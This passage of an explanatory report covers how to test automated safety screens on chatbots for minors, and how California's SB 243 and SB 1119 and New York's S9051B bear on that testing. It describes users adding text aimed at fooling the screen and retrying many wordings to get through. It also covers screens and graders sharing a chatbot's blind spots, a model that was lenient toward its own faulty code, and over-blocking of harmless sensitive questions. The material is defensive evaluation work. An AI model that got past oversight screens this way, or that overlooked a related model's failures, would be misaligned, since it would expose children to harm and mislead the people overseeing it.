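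An overall false alarm rate can hide this harm. Suppose 5,000 of the 999,000 harmless messages come from young people who want help with a sensitive subject, and the screen flags 30% of those and 0.85% of the rest. It raises about 1,500 false alarms in the first group and about 8,450 in the second, yet the overall rate is still about 1%. The test set should therefore include a separate group of harmless messages about self-harm, abuse, eating disorders, drugs and sexual health, with its own false alarm rate.

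How much a false alarm costs depends on what the software does next. If M is the harm of a miss, F is the harm of a false alarm and p is the probability that a message is harmful, the software should act when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M).

Showing a crisis line's number does little harm when the user doesn't need it. If a miss does 99 times as much harm, the threshold for showing it is 1%. Alerting a parent can do much more damage, for instance by revealing a teenager's sexuality to a hostile family. If a false alert does half as much harm as a miss, the threshold for alerting a parent is 33%. A service can offer support at a low threshold and save stronger actions for clearer cases. Safeguarding experts should help choose the values for the harm of a false alert (F) and of a miss (M) in advance.

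The formula needs a trustworthy probability, and a screen's raw score may not be one. In *Safety-Flag*, the dedicated screens' probabilities were off by an average of 13 percentage points, compared with about 20 for general-purpose models, even though the benchmark excluded datasets known to overlap with the screens' training. Errors of that size make a 1% threshold meaningless until the developer adjusts the scores to match labelled data.

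The labelled data must also reflect how rare harm is. Suppose a test set is half harmful and half harmless, and 90% of its messages with a certain score are harmful, which is odds of 9 to 1. In live traffic, where only one message in a thousand is harmful, the odds at that score fall to 9 to 999, so fewer than 1% of those messages are harmful. A developer who kept the test set's probability would alert parents to thousands of harmless conversations.

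### Failures that the chatbot and the screen share

A screen that checks replies has to catch the failures of one particular chatbot. If the two models are related, the screen may have the same blind spots and let through the replies that the chatbot's own safety training failed to prevent. The share of risky prompts that end with harmful text reaching the user is

(share that get a harmful reply) × (share of those replies that the screen misses).

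The second figure must be measured on the chatbot's own harmful replies. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of risky prompts get a harmful reply. If the screen misses 5% of these replies, users see 100 harmful replies for every 100,000 risky prompts. If it misses 40%, they see 800. A test on harmful replies from unrelated chatbots could give a 5% miss rate in both cases.

A gap that wide is possible in principle, since GPT-5 was far more lenient towards its own faulty code than towards other models' code. But we can't predict from that result how often a screen will miss unsafe advice.

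To measure how often the screen misses the chatbot's harmful replies, the developer has to collect a sample of them. If 2% of risky prompts produce a harmful reply, getting 300 takes about 15,000 risky prompts. People or a grader unrelated to the screen should pick out the harmful replies, because a related grader might discard the ones the screen would miss.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (2026) sensibly measures harmful content that gets through separately from harmless content that the system blocks. But the researchers used ChatGPT 5, along with a targeted manual audit, to judge replies from OpenAI's own product. If ChatGPT 5 missed the same problems as the product, the measured leak rate would be too low, unless the audit also covered replies that ChatGPT 5 had rated appropriate.

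If the screen catches a smaller share of harmful replies from its own chatbot than from other chatbots, the developer should test an unrelated screen on the same replies and switch if that screen catches more of them.

### Messages addressed to the screen

A teenager can add text to a message that is meant to influence the screen, such as a claim that the message belongs to an approved school project. The teenager can also ask the chatbot to repeat the claim in its reply, so that it also reaches the screen that checks replies. The developer should run the paired test, with and without the added text, on both messages and replies.

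A screen that is rarely bypassed on a single attempt may still not be good enough. If each new wording has a 2% chance of working and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 50 wordings has a 64% chance of getting through at least once. They can then share the wording that worked with friends. The test should record the chance of getting through at least once in 1, 10 and 50 attempts.

Limiting retries would treat teenagers who reword a genuine question after being wrongly blocked like those who are trying to get around the rules. Sending repeated attempts to a human reviewer is slower, but the reviewer can tell the two groups apart.

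### From a silent run to full release

The next step is to run the screen on live traffic, recording its verdicts without acting on them. This gives a realistic false alarm rate because the messages contain the usual mix of topics, slang and typing errors. If the screen flagged 30 of 3,000 randomly chosen messages that people judged harmless, the rate is 1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.7% to 1.4%.

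Misses are much harder to find. In the example of a million messages, only about one in 20,000 unflagged messages is harmful, so people who read 10,000 at random would more likely than not find none. They will find more by reading messages that scored just below the threshold. If the 20,000 highest-scoring unflagged messages contain 40 of the 50 misses, reading 5,000 of them should turn up about 10. But reading only high-scoring messages won't find the misses that the screen scored as clearly harmless.

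A second screen can find some of the harmful messages that the first one misses and help estimate the miss rate. Suppose the second screen flags 900 messages that people confirm are harmful, and the first screen caught 855 of them. This suggests that the first screen misses 5% of harmful messages. The estimate is reliable only if the two screens' errors are independent. If they tend to miss the same messages, the first screen might catch 890 of the 900 and appear to miss only 1.1%, even though it still misses 5% of all harmful messages. An unrelated second screen makes such an underestimate less likely but doesn't rule it out.

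A silent run must not leave a child in danger. Existing safeguards should stay on, and someone should be ready to act if the new screen detects an emergency. The reviewers also have to read minors' private messages, so the team should limit who can see them and for how long.

After the silent run, the developer can turn the screen on for a small share of users. Suppose the million messages are one day's traffic. A release to 1% of users would produce about 109 flags a day, and people could review them all. It would also include only about 10 harmful messages a day, so observing 300 would take a month. Full release would produce 10,940 flags a day, which is 182 hours of work at one minute each, so the developer has to decide before then which flags people will continue to review. It should also decide in advance what false alarm rate or number of serious misses would stop the release.

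Users need a way to appeal a block without going through a parent, because the question may be about that parent. A low number of appeals is weak evidence that the screen is working, since a teenager who was nervous about asking a question may not want to appeal when it is blocked.

The developer should repeat the tests after any change to the screen's model, prompt or policy. It should also repeat them after a change to the chatbot, because a new version may fail in ways the screen has not dealt with before. Rerunning the old test items shows which verdicts have changed. The developer should add new items each time, since it may have tuned the screen to the old ones.

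### What California and New York require

Three recent US state laws cover chatbots and minors, but none sets a maximum miss rate or false alarm rate for automated screening.

| Law | Signed | Main duty that affects screening | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243, California | October 2025 | A protocol to prevent self-harm content and refer users to crisis services | Yearly reports from July 2027 |
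| SB 1119, California | September 2026 | "Reasonable measures" against a list of harmful outputs, from July 2027 | Risk assessments and independent audits |
| S9051B, New York | October 2026 | A ban on listed "unsafe" features for minors, from January 2027 | No testing or reporting requirement for screens |

SB 243 comes closest to a standard for measurement. It requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025), but doesn't define these methods or set a required accuracy. Operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. That number can't show whether a screen works, because it rises with both correct detections and false alarms and leaves out every miss.

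SB 1119, or Adam's Law, requires much more testing. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires an operator to assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. The text ties these assessments to releases, though some accounts, including Biometric Update's, describe them as annual. The operator must cite the public benchmarks it consulted and describe any other evaluations. If it used only public benchmarks, it must justify that choice. A good justification may be hard to write, because most benchmarks for children offer little evidence about their graders' accuracy.

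A "substantial modification" is an update that materially changes how the chatbot functions or performs. Editing one sentence of a screen's policy may not qualify. But an edit that changes 0.2% of verdicts would change 2,000 in a million messages, so a careful developer will test more often than the law requires.

Independent auditors must describe the operator's safeguards and document how the operator tested whether they work. The first audit is due by January 2029, or before release for chatbots that come out later. Operators then need a new audit every two years and before any substantial modification that increases the risk to children. Operators with revenue below $500 million are exempt from audits until 2032 but must still assess the risks (National Law Review, 2026). An audit could reveal that an operator tested its screen on 50 easy messages, and the auditor, a prosecutor or a court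 would then have to decide whether that was reasonable.

The law also deals with two problems that a badly designed screen could make worse. Its list of harmful outputs doesn't prevent a chatbot from giving children suitable information about abuse, neglect or bullying. And when a child seems to be in imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, an operator may notify a parent only if doing so doesn't risk serious harm to the child. The operator can instead connect the child directly to a crisis line. A screen has to detect enough about the situation for the software to choose between these two responses.

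SB 1119 also removes SB 243's special duties towards users an operator knows are minors, such as reminding them to take a break. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the new duties don't start until 1 July, so the text seems to leave a six-month gap.

New York's law is worded more strictly than California's and has no equivalent of its "reasonable measures". The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bans features that generate certain outputs "at any point" in an interaction with a minor. The banned outputs include sexually explicit material, promotion of self-harm, encouragement to keep secrets, flattery, and claims to be human or to have a personal relationship with the user. The Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) notes that the definition is broad enough to cover chatbots not marketed as companions. Since November 2025, New York has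 also required AI companions to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users to crisis services, according to the New York Governor's Office's *Letter Notifies AI Companions About New Safeguards*.

Penalties under S9051B can reach $25,000 per violation, but the text has no rule for counting violations. In the illustrative example, 100 harmful replies reach users if the screen misses 5% of the chatbot's failures. If all the users were minors in New York and a court counted each reply separately, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 million. With a 40% miss rate, it would be $20 million. California's penalties are up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one.

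The two states also differ on how much of a user's history a screen may safely use. More context helps a screen recognise danger, but New York's list of unsafe features includes using information about a minor's health or well-being from an earlier session or more than 12 hours before. A screen that connected today's message with yesterday's mention of self-harm might fall under that wording. California turns off a chatbot's long-term memory for children by default, but makes an exception for information necessary for a child's safety.

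### The case against strict duties

Critics of these laws argue mainly that vague rules will lead companies to block too much. ITIF objects to proposals for a general "duty of care" to design services that prevent harm to minors. It argues that people disagree about what is harmful, and that companies will avoid lawsuits by making it harder to get useful information on mental health, suicide, eating disorders and sexuality. It also warns that content rules may violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. It would prefer parental controls and an optional device setting that tells apps a user is a child.

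The threshold formula somewhat supports the prediction about over-blocking. If a company pays for misses but not for false alarms, F is close to zero for that company, and so is its threshold for blocking a message. ITIF offers no measurements of chatbots before and after such a law, so the size of the effect is unknown. California's exception for information about abuse should reduce the effect, but only if developers put the exception into the screen's policy and test whether the screen applies it.

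ITIF supports narrower duties and praises the crisis-referral rules in SB 243 and similar laws, which require a helpful response to a fairly specific danger. False alarms also do less harm under a referral rule, because a user who sees an unnecessary helpline number can keep talking.

The objection to vagueness is strongest for New York's rules on conversation. ITIF notes that one user may find "please" and "thank you" polite while another finds them sycophantic. It was writing about an earlier draft, which covered outputs that "prioritize" flattery or sycophancy. The final version seems broader because it covers outputs that "engage in" either. California's final text is narrower and refers to excessive praise or flattery that is out of proportion to the context. Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* reports that Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy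 Forum, a data protection nonprofit, told the Associated Press that several of New York's categories are broadly worded or undefined.

A developer can test whether a rule is too vague for a screen to enforce by having child-development experts label the same replies. If they label 200 replies for flattery and rarely agree, there are no reliable labels to check the screen against, so nobody can calculate a meaningful miss rate. The same experts would probably agree much more often about encouragement to self-harm. A screen can therefore enforce some parts of the New York law much more reliably than others, although the penalties are the same.

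Business groups also object to the scope and cost of the laws. The Business Council, a New York business association, argued in *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026) that an earlier version of S9051B would cover educational and research tools. The final law exempts research and technical tools only if they can't respond on other topics, so a general chatbot that a student uses for homework is still likely to be covered. Tech:NYC, an industry group, made a similar complaint about the final law, according to Khaleej Times' *New York passes law restricting minors' use of AI chatbots* (2026). According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, a coalition led by the state's Chamber of Commerce called SB 1119's duties overly prescriptive, and another group said they would fall disproportionately on startups.

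The cost argument has some merit, because a small company needs about as many harmful examples for a test as a large one. Labelling the 10,800 items in the earlier example twice, at one minute each, would take 360 hours of experts' time, and testing harmless messages would take more. A shared, regularly renewed test set could spread that cost, but each company would still have to test for its own chatbot's failures. OpenAI, unlike some companies, supports SB 1119, and Common Sense Media, which advised on OpenAI's policies for teenagers, called New York's law the strongest of its kind in the country.

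A legal accuracy standard would make the duties clearer, but a badly designed one could make over-blocking worse. A screen that blocks every message has a miss rate of zero, so it would pass a standard that limits only misses. A screen could also meet a limit on the overall false alarm rate and still block 30% of young people who ask for help. A workable standard would have to limit both rates for each age group and language, set a separate false alarm limit for sensitive but harmless questions, and require a test on the chatbot's own failures. Someone other than the company would also have to choose the test messages.
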